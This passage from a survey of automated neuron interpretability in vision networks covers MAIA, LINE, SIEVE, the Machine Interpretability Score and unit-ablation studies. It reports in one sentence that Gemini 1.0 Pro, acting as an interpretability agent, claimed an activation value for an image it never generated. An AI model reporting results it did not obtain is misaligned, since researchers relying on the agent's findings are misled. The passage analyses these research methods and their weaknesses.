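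Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true rule and chose which of two descriptions better matched it. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. They preferred MAIA's to the experts' in 53%, nearly an even split. One might have expected MILAN to do well, because the concepts came from the 60,000 human descriptions collected to train it.

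These units are simpler than many real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues could include only concepts that the object-finding model recognises, which excluded edges and visual patterns such as the spokes shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. A result close to the experts' therefore shows that MAIA can recover simple rules about nameable things, but gives little evidence of how well it labels units whose rule is hard to put into words.

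### Whether the experiments made the difference

MAIA runs experiments and also uses a more capable model than MILAN, and either difference could explain its better labels. The researchers tested this by limiting MAIA's tools. On the CLIP network, the average activation was 2.34 when MAIA could use only ImageNet's top images, 3.62 with pictures from Stable Diffusion and 4.34 with pictures from DALL-E 3, a better generator. On the ResNet-152, the figures were 3.53, 3.56 and 4.64, so generated pictures helped much there only when they came from DALL-E 3. DINO also gained from generated pictures, but slightly less with DALL-E 3 than with Stable Diffusion.

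Another experiment compared MAIA with GPT-4V working from top images alone. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four dog breeds in generated pictures where each breed usually had its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle. On test pictures with different pairings, the network's accuracy was only 73.1%. The researchers then had MAIA judge whether each of 50 informative units from the last layer responded to one breed regardless of background. MAIA accepted 22, and a simple classifier trained on those units reached 83.7%.

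GPT-4V described the same 50 units from their top images, without running experiments. The researchers kept the 23 units it described in terms of dogs rather than backgrounds, and a classifier using those reached only 69.0%. The same procedure with MILAN's descriptions gave 78.6%. This suggests that a more capable model isn't enough and testing the breeds against different backgrounds mattered. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers asked MAIA directly about reliance on the background but sorted the other two sets of descriptions by hand.

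### MAIA's failures and later versions

Many of MAIA's mistakes come from faulty images. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object, changed too much of the scene or did nothing. The image generator had trouble leaving out an expected object, such as the flag on a flagpole, and sometimes gave an attribute to the wrong object. If MAIA misses the error, it draws the wrong conclusion from the unit's activation.

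MAIA is also prone to confirmation bias. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more than any of the top photographs had. It then returned a label specific to that picture without testing anything more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that it draws conclusions from small samples and still needs human supervision.

Two other models of the time, LLaVA-Next, which was free to download, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, did worse at the task. Both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated.

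These results used models from 2023 and early 2024, and much better vision-language models and image generators now exist. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which adapts MAIA's tools and can run on newer models, particularly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can also reuse variables from earlier experiments and decide how to display its results. Another successor, OpenMAIA (2025), uses open-source models. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives MAIA shorter instructions for vision-language models that run locally, and uses it to label the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders. This version encourages experiments with one to three new pictures or edits at a time, and prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

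Together these show that MAIA no longer depends on GPT-4V. But nobody seems to have used a current model to repeat the 2024 comparison with MILAN and human experts on the same units. Newer models would probably form better hypotheses and follow instructions more reliably, and the DALL-E 3 results suggest that better generators would help too. Nobody knows how close the labels would come to the experts' on real photographs.

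### LINE: searching for the most activating concept

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the free-form experiments with a fixed loop. The loop uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which receives a list of concepts with scores for how strongly each one activates the unit, but no images.

To start the scoreboard, a program runs 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. It keeps the five class names with the highest average activation and adds five at random, so that the search doesn't begin too narrowly. It then scores these ten again on generated pictures, to make them comparable with later entries. Each round has four steps:

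1. The language model proposes a new concept based on the scoreboard. If "strawberry" and "cherry" have high scores, for example, it might propose "red fruit".
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five pictures of the concept with varied angles and lighting.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the program records the unit's activation on each.
4. The average of the five activations becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.

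After ten rounds, the language model gets the top three concepts and suggests a more general one, which the program scores in the same way. The label is the concept with the highest score overall.

The search for unit 1255 began with class names including "pool table" and "dumbbell". These led the language model towards exercise and then to "weightlifting", which scored higher than any of the initial names. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting", so the label didn't change. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the summary captures the unit's broader meaning. It could equally be an artificial mix of two unrelated concepts, since a polysemantic unit might respond to both pool tables and weightlifting. The average activation for a mixed phrase can't distinguish these possibilities.

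Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 variables in each of six networks. In the ResNets, they used units from the last convolutional layer and averaged each activation map. In the two transformers, they used values from the final output rather than feed-forward units, so the transformer variables may be weaker candidates for labels. They compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). INVERT searches for the concept or formula that best separates active from inactive images. In DnD, models describe crops of the images that activate a unit most, then summarise the descriptions.

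One of their measures is the AUC, the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a random control image does (chance is 0.5). The other measure is the correlation test that Oikarinen and Weng used for linear explanations, with SigLIP predicting the unit's activations on real images from its label.

| Network | Training images | AUC: LINE | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | Correlation: LINE | Correlation: CLIP-Dissect | Correlation: DnD |
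|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | its own collection | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

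LINE has the highest AUC on every network, but this measure favours it. LINE chooses the label whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and the test then uses the same generator to make more pictures from that label. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, FLUX, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'.

The correlations don't depend on generated pictures, and they are very low. LINE has the highest average, at 0.047 against 0.041 for DnD, though a software bug affected DnD on the transformers, and DnD did better than LINE on both scene-trained networks. Correlations this low are poor support for Zaigrajew and colleagues' conclusion that LINE's labels fit the full range of a unit's activations. The labels seem to identify something that activates the unit strongly but to predict little about its response to ordinary images.

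LINE's language model supplied the winning label for about 25% of units on average, and an ImageNet class name from the initial scoreboard won for the rest. LINE's advantage may therefore come more from measuring the unit's response to each candidate directly than from the language model's proposals. In an experiment on two scene-trained ResNets with 20 rounds, double the usual number, results improved rapidly until about the fifth round and steadily until the fifteenth. The final summary supplied about 4% of the labels in that experiment. On a ResNet-50, replacing Stable Diffusion XL with FLUX made no statistically significant difference to the highest activations found.

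Finally, they used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. In a scene-trained ResNet-50, removing a volcano reduced one unit's activation almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. This tests whether the object is necessary for the unit to activate strongly, which LINE's scores don't test. However, these are selected examples, and the editor sometimes left the object in place or damaged the rest of the picture.

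### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

LINE and MAIA return a label for every unit they examine. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that some units have no clear function and that describing them is misleading. Their method, SIEVE, first excludes such units and later discards labels that fail a test.

To select units, SIEVE divides the 99th percentile of a unit's activations on the probe dataset by the median. A high ratio means the unit responds much more strongly to some images than to a typical one. Ji and colleagues require a ratio above 10, then take the 20 images that most activate each remaining unit.

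To form hypotheses, the program crops each image to the most active region and groups similar crops together. This gives a polysemantic unit a chance to have several labels. CLIP compares each group with a list of concepts, and the two that fit best become hypotheses. Verification then uses an image generator to draw pictures of each hypothesis and measures the activation rate:

AR = (number of generated pictures with activation above T) / (number of generated pictures)

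The threshold T is the level that the unit exceeds on only 1% of the real images. For unit 162 in a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the beard label is probably wrong even though it came from images that activated the unit strongly. Across the network, SIEVE discards hypotheses whose activation rate is below the initial average.

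Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, concentrating on the second-to-last layer. For the ResNet-50, the mean activation rate was 86% with SIEVE, 58% with CLIP-Dissect and 46% with MILAN. For the ResNet-18, it was 84% with SIEVE and 57% with CLIP-Dissect when both used a list of 3,000 common words.

This comparison strongly favours SIEVE. It removes labels with low activation rates and then reports the average rate of those that remain, while the other methods have no such filter. Removing each part of the method from the ResNet-50 experiment shows how much this matters:

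| Version of SIEVE | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86% |
| Without grouping the crops | 82% |
| Without selecting units | 78% |
| Without verification | 73% |
| Without any of the three | 46% |

Verification adds 13 percentage points, more than either of the other parts, but some increase was inevitable. Without verification the rate is 73%, well above CLIP-Dissect's 58%, although selection has already excluded units that lack a clear preference. The exact cut-off for selection hardly matters, since ratios between 4 and 12 all gave a rate of about 86%.

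Labels for output units can be checked against the true class names, without using the activation rate. On the ResNet-50, the average similarity in meaning between the label and the class name was 0.455 with SIEVE and 0.454 with CLIP-Dissect, using the better word list for each. On the scene-trained network, CLIP-Dissect scored slightly higher. Verification therefore made almost no difference to accuracy on these units, though they may be too easy to show its benefits. It may be mainly useful for identifying doubtful labels rather than finding better ones.

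Ji and colleagues also ablated a unit in the ResNet-50 that responds to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives. This is evidence that the network uses the unit for what its label describes, which the activation rate alone could not have shown.

### What these experiments can refute

LINE's score and SIEVE's activation rate both measure whether pictures of a concept activate the unit, but not whether other pictures activate it just as much. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs and its label is "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of curly-haired dogs would activate it, and the label would pass. Finding the mistake requires testing a smooth-haired dog, which should have little effect if the label is right. MAIA can run such a test, but only if its model generates the alternative hypothesis.

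The choice of hypotheses can limit which labels a search finds. In LINE, one unit responded to something like graduation clothes, but none of the ImageNet classes on the initial scoreboard suggested this concept, and the language model never found it. SIEVE is more limited because it takes its hypotheses from a fixed list of concepts, so if verification rejects all of them, it has no way to propose a better one.

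A correct label can also score poorly because the generator can't draw it. One of LINE's proposals was "weighted axis", which is too abstract for a recognisable picture, so its low score isn't evidence about the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble with medical and satellite images. Ji and colleagues measured it on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, where SIEVE's mean activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for the scene-trained network. The generated pictures differed visibly from the real ones in perspective and texture. When a unit fails to respond to such a picture, either the label or the picture may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the activation alone.

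## Comparing many networks with an automatic interpretability score

It is hard to use labels to compare how understandable different networks are. When a labelling method does badly on one network, the problem may be the method's word list or image generator rather than the network's units. Another approach tests, without labels, whether people who have seen what activates a unit can predict its response to new pictures. If they can, they have grasped some pattern in its behaviour, even if they can't name it.

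### The human experiment

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this approach to test whether larger networks and larger training sets produce more understandable units. They had some reason to expect that larger networks would, because a larger network can spread its features over more units, so fewer units should have to represent several features at once.

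In each trial, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The worker also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chose the one that matched the strongly activating set. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 50%. The reference images were ImageNet photographs in one version of the experiment and synthetic images optimised to activate the unit in another.

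The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and had 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were a DenseNet-201, a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), a ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 made robust to adversarial images, and CLIP versions of the ResNet-50 and the transformer. The CLIP versions were trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and the ordinary ResNet-50 on about one million ImageNet photographs. For each network, the researchers randomly picked layers and one unit from each, usually 84 units in all. In the transformers they used only feed-forward layers. About 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

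With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt-B and the transformer scored lower than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did for every network where the researchers tried them.

The experiment can rule out a large benefit from scale but not a small one. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they thought mattered in practice. The range of sizes was also modest by current standards, since DINOv3 has about 75 times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B.

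A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. The researchers repeated the test on the ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and it dropped further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, accuracy was close to chance. How well people understood a unit in the easy test did not reliably predict how well they understood it in the harder tests. Participants had apparently learned what the most activating images look like, but not how the unit behaves in general.

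### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann and colleagues released their data to help others automate the test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt with LPIPS, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. The program chose whichever new photograph LPIPS rated as more similar to the strongly activating references. It predicted people's choices moderately well for units in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (chance is 0.5), but less well for later layers.

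*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). The score uses DreamSim, a newer similarity model that combines several vision networks and was further trained on people's judgements of which images look alike.

For each unit, a program finds the 200 images in ImageNet's training set that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least. From these it builds 20 tasks like those in the human experiment. Each task has a strongly activating new image q⁺, a weakly activating one q⁻, and two sets of nine reference images, E⁺ and E⁻. With s(q, E) for the average similarity between image q and the images in E, the program computes how much closer each new image is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

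Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

A fixed classifier turns the difference between these values into the probability of a correct choice, and the MIS is the average over the N = 20 tasks:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

MIS = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

The constant α, the only free parameter, controls how confident the classifier is. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it on 5% of the units with human scores and report α = 0.16, but this can't be right for the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and p could never exceed 0.66, yet typical scores are above 0.8. The numbers make sense if the program divides by 0.16 instead, which is the same as setting α to 6.25.

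Take a unit with only two tasks and these invented similarities:

| Task | New image | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q⁺ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | q⁻ | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| 2 | q⁺ | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | q⁻ | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In the first task, Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.30. Multiplying by 6.25 gives 1.875, and applying σ gives a probability of 0.87. In the second task, both new images are slightly closer to the strong references, so the difference is only 0.02 and the probability is 0.53. The unit's MIS is the average, 0.70. The classifier would choose correctly in both tasks, but the score is well below 1 because the second probability is barely above chance.

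### Agreement with people

The MIS closely reproduced the results of the human experiment. The correlation between machine and human scores was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure could reach only about 0.82 for single units, because each human score is based on about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. Two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS, ranked the networks about as well but agreed less with people on single units.

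In a stricter test, the researchers predicted human scores before collecting them. They selected the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. The high group had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, while the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. They then ran the human experiment on these units with 236 new participants. People did best on the high group, worst on the low group and in between on randomly chosen units, and their scores were close to the predictions. The correlation between MIS and human scores across the new units was 0.85, though choosing units from both extremes tends to raise a correlation.

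### A survey of 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Nearly all the networks came from timm, a public library of vision models, and all had at least some training on ImageNet. The researchers left out each network's first and last layers, as well as units whose activation never changes.

The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored around 0.95 in nearly every network, so the differences came mostly from the lowest-scoring units. In the networks with the most variable scores, a separate group of units scored just above 0.5, so their strongly and weakly activating images are almost impossible to tell apart. The four networks with the most variable scores were three ResMLPs and a gMixer, which are built mainly from fully connected layers and are neither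 convolutional networks nor transformers.

More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.55, but the decline was gradual. GoogLeNet classifies 69% of ImageNet photographs correctly and has an average MIS of 0.908, one version of ResNet-50 reaches 81% with 0.901, and a CAFormer reaches 88% with 0.864. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of scale, since the networks differ in architecture, training data and training method as well as size. The survey supports the human experiment's finding that progress in vision has not made units easier to understand, but it doesn't show that size itself makes them harder to understand.

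The score also varied within networks:

- **Layer type.** Linear layers scored highest on average, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences were small but statistically significant.
- **Depth.** Scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth.
- **Width.** Layers that were wide compared with others in the same network scored higher. This fits the idea that a layer with more units has less need to put several features in one.

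The survey's main results make the trends for depth and width look stronger than they are, because Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the layers in groups, which removes most of the variation. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between score and depth was 0.85 across 30 groups but only about 0.4 across individual layers. The correlation with width was 0.94 across five groups and about 0.25 across individual layers. Later layers are often wider, so part of the width effect may come from depth. In the human experiment, depth clearly predicted interpretability only in the two CLIP networks.

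The results for transformers have a further uncertainty. The researchers say they followed the human experiment and used only "the linear layers in each attention head", but that experiment used feed-forward layers. The choice of layer matters because Ghiasi and colleagues found variables in the attention step much harder to interpret.

To see how scores change during training, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The untrained network already scored above chance, because many of its units respond to colour. After one epoch the average score jumped to about 0.93, mostly because of the later layers. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more useful ones that are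 harder to recognise. The images they show for a few units whose scores dropped a lot fit this explanation, but they did not test it further.

### Why the score disagrees with Network Dissection

GoogLeNet came first of 835 networks in this survey but only fourth of the five architectures that Network Dissection ranked by unique detectors. The two rankings use different layers, since Network Dissection's covers only the last convolutional layer. Adding units to a layer also cannot reduce its count of unique detectors, but it lowers the average MIS if the new units score lower on average than the existing ones. Dozens of consistent airplane units would raise a network's average MIS but add only one unique detector.

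Even for a single unit, matching a named concept and responding to similar-looking images are different properties. Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails, a concept Broden does not label, could get a high MIS because its top images share a visible pattern. Another unit could pass Network Dissection's low threshold for "chair" while its top images show office chairs, sofas and dining rooms that look quite different overall. Such a unit might get a low MIS because DreamSim compares whole images, regardless of where the unit is active.

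The two measures disagree most clearly during training. The number of unique detectors in the scene-recognising AlexNet grew, whereas the ResNet-50's average MIS mostly fell. These results are compatible, though they come from different networks and tasks. Early in training, many units may respond to the same few simple things, which makes them easy to recognise but adds little to the number of distinct concepts. Which measure is better depends on whether one wants to know how many things a network's units distinguish or how easily a person could understand a typical unit.

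### High scores for units that nobody understands

People can also do well on the test without knowing what activates a unit. Suppose the weakly activating references all show corn, and so does one of the new photographs. A participant can rule that photograph out and choose the other, even if the strongly activating images seem to have nothing in common.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this shortcut matters. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right in 60.0% of trials for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the ViT-B/32. In the original experiment, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the ViT-B/32 80%. Relative to these new baselines, the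 ViT-B/32 did better, scoring about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. This undermines fine comparisons between networks in the human experiment, though it doesn't suggest that scale would have helped much.

The MIS has the same weakness. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.20 to both sets of references, so that Δ₊ is 0, while q⁻ has a similarity of 0.20 to the strong references and 0.50 to the weak ones. Then Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.30 and p is 0.87, as in the first task of the worked example, although the strongly activating images don't resemble one another at all. The MIS correlates closely with human scores, but this doesn't show that it avoids the weakness, because people can take the same shortcut.

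A unit can also be consistent and still mislead people. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2023 that the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would probably show birds. Participants would match birds with birds and score highly while believing that the unit detects birds. The MIS can't reveal this mistake, because it uses only existing photographs and doesn't measure what people think the unit detects. It also excludes activations between the extremes of the unit's range, where people in the human experiment did much worse.

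The score also does not measure whether the network uses the unit, since it would stay the same if every later layer ignored the unit's activations.

These gaps would matter more if engineers trained networks to score well, which is one use Zimmermann and colleagues have in mind. They warn that such a network might score very well while remaining hard to understand. For instance, it could raise its score by making each unit's weakest images more alike.

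### Harder tests for people

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. They tested dictionary features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and chose those that contributed most to recognising ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heat maps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described it in their own words. After quality checks, the researchers had about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six transformers.

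In the table, a location score of 50 is chance. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were in meaning.

| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | human labels | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | human labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | no labels | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
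| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | no labels | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

The four general-purpose encoders all scored below ViT-B, the supervised transformer of the same size. The conference paper *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports a similar result. The comparison may favour supervised networks somewhat, because the photographs and the choice of features both came from ImageNet classification. The larger of the two supervised transformers did better at the location task, so larger networks don't necessarily have features that are harder to understand, but one pair of networks is weak evidence.

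People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and described them least consistently. Their confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand a feature.

Across the six networks, those whose features were active in small, confined regions had higher location scores, with a correlation of 0.91. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among single units and found none. The difference could come from the features, the tests or the small number of networks.

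Colin and colleagues still needed people, and nobody seems to have automated their location test. For written descriptions, vision-language models might do part of the work. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a pilot in which four people and two models, GPT-5.4 and a small Gemini model, rated how clearly sets of generated images conveyed each of 100 dictionary features. The people and both models rated the same image-generation method highest. This is encouraging, but it is easier to agree on the best of three methods than on which features are understandable.

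## Ablation in scene classifiers and two-task networks: what each unit is used for

Removing one unit from a scene classifier can leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged but make it much worse at recognising one kind of scene. In a two-task network, removing a unit may impair only one task. An ablation therefore reveals more about a unit's use when researchers measure each class and each task separately.

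### Removing a class's most important units

Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time, and ranked the units for each class by how much accuracy that class lost. Accuracy here means how well the network separates a class from all the others, with the two sides weighted equally so that guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removal of whole groups on separate validation images, so chance errors in the validation images could not affect the ranking.

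For ski resorts, the results were:

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units (snow, mountains, houses and trees) lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0%. These losses are more severe than they look because the baseline is 50%. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%.

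Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing each class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. With only the 20 most important units for ski resorts left, the network could still separate ski resorts from scenes in general, but it could hardly name any other scene.

Bau and colleagues also made changes to photographs, too small for people to see, that caused the network to misclassify them. When the network classified an altered photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom, the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active although the photograph showed none. Across 1,000 altered images, the units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original and false classes.

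### Large losses in single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, had already found that removing a single unit can have a large effect on particular classes. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

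The largest of 365 changes in accuracy will look big partly by chance, and a few unrelated classes gained accuracy. But chance doesn't explain why the classes that lost the most accuracy so closely matched the pictures that activated the unit.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units matter no more than others. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts the loss in overall accuracy, but they found that it predicts the largest loss in any one class well. An average over hundreds of classes conceals that loss. This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where Morcos and colleagues found their negative correlation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 50-point loss in one of them would noticeably lower overall accuracy, by 5 points.

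### Why a label does not settle a unit's use

The uses of some units are harder to predict than a bed unit's role in recognizing bedrooms. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it most impaired the network's recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. This makes sense in hindsight because all three often carry lettering, but few people would have named those classes from a description of the unit.

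How well a unit matches a concept is also only a rough guide to its importance. Class selectivity was a better predictor of the largest loss in a single class. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the highest IoU scores tended to be important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. For example, a unit that detects trees can help with dozens of outdoor scenes without being essential to any of them.

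The ski resort experiment measured the damage first and looked at the labels afterwards. Bau and colleagues did the reverse with a generator that produces pictures of churches. They set to zero the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees, then generated 10,000 pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. In this case the labels did predict what the units were for, although nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to produce trees.

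They also switched on 20 door units at chosen places in the picture. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The effect of setting the same units to the same values can therefore depend on the rest of the network's activity.

### Related and unrelated tasks in one AlexNet

All the classes in a scene classifier belong to one task. Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, studied networks with two tasks and measured how much each unit contributed to each task. Their interest came from an influential theory in neuroscience that divides the visual system into one pathway for recognising things and another for guiding actions. They suspected that a network would develop a similar division if its tasks had little in common.

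Two AlexNets were trained on the same half a million ImageNet photographs, each with a three-letter label printed over it in a random size, colour and position. Each network had two output layers, one of which classified the object into one of 234 fine categories. In the first network, the other output layer classified the object into one of 15 coarse categories, which is a closely related task. In the second, it identified which of 15 labels was printed on the photograph, which has almost nothing to do with the object.

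Both networks learned their tasks well. The correct fine category was missing from the five best guesses for 14.0% of images in the related network and 15.2% in the unrelated one. For the second task, the figures were 2.9% for coarse categories and 4.9% for text.

Scholte and colleagues did not set units to zero, because later layers still treat a zero as information. Instead they marginalised each unit out, which means averaging the network's answers over many random versions of the unit:

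p(y | x, Θ∖θ) = Σ_θ p(y | x, Θ) p(θ)

Here x is an image, y is a class, Θ stands for all the network's weights and θ for the weights of the one unit. The left side is the probability of the class when the unit's weights are unknown. The researchers approximated the sum with 100 random sets of weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the learned ones. They then compared the odds of the class with and without the unit:

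WE = log₂ odds(y | x, Θ) − log₂ odds(y | x, Θ∖θ), where odds = p / (1 − p)

WE stands for weighted evidence. Suppose the network gives the correct dog breed a probability of 0.90, and this drops to 0.80 when the researchers marginalise out a unit. The odds fall from 9 to 4, so the weighted evidence for the breed is log₂(9/4), or 1.17. If the probability of the correct text falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, the weighted evidence for the text is 0.15. On this image, the unit contributes nearly eight times as much to naming the breed as to reading the text.

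The researchers measured a unit's contribution to a whole task by taking the absolute value of its weighted evidence, averaging this over more than 500 images, using only correct predictions, and then averaging over the task's classes. Evidence against a class therefore counts as much as evidence for it.

The random weights had a variance of 1, which is questionable because the learned weights of an AlexNet are usually much smaller. Most of the random versions were probably closer to adding strong noise than to removing a unit, so the scores may partly measure how well the network tolerates noise.

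### Where the tasks shared units

In layers 2 to 5, units in the related network contributed to both tasks much more equally than units in the unrelated network. In the unrelated network, sharing declined towards the later layers, although every layer had some units that contributed to both tasks. This fits Misra and colleagues' earlier finding that the best place to split a network depends on the pair of tasks.

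The network trained on two unrelated tasks shared less of its first layer between them than Scholte and colleagues had predicted. They had expected even unrelated tasks to share this layer, since edges and colours are useful for almost anything. They suggest that reading text requires detecting little more than horizontal and vertical lines, so most first-layer units do not help with it. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the units that text recognition relied on were the ones that detect such lines.

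Many units contributed to the fine-category task but little to the other task. The researchers think this is because telling more than 200 categories apart takes more units than telling 15 apart.

In the fully connected layers of both networks, removing a single unit usually had little effect on either task. Scholte and colleagues attribute this to the large number of units and to dropout, which discourages units from depending on one another. Both tasks still depend on these layers as a whole, because everything that reaches the outputs passes through them.

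The comparison between the two networks is well controlled, since both used the same images and both second tasks had 15 classes. However, Scholte and colleagues show the sharing as coloured maps without percentages, and compare only one network of each kind. Their related tasks are also an extreme case, because an object's fine category completely determines its coarse one. Tasks such as estimating depth and outlining objects would fall somewhere between the two networks' cases, but this experiment doesn't show where.

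### Faces and objects

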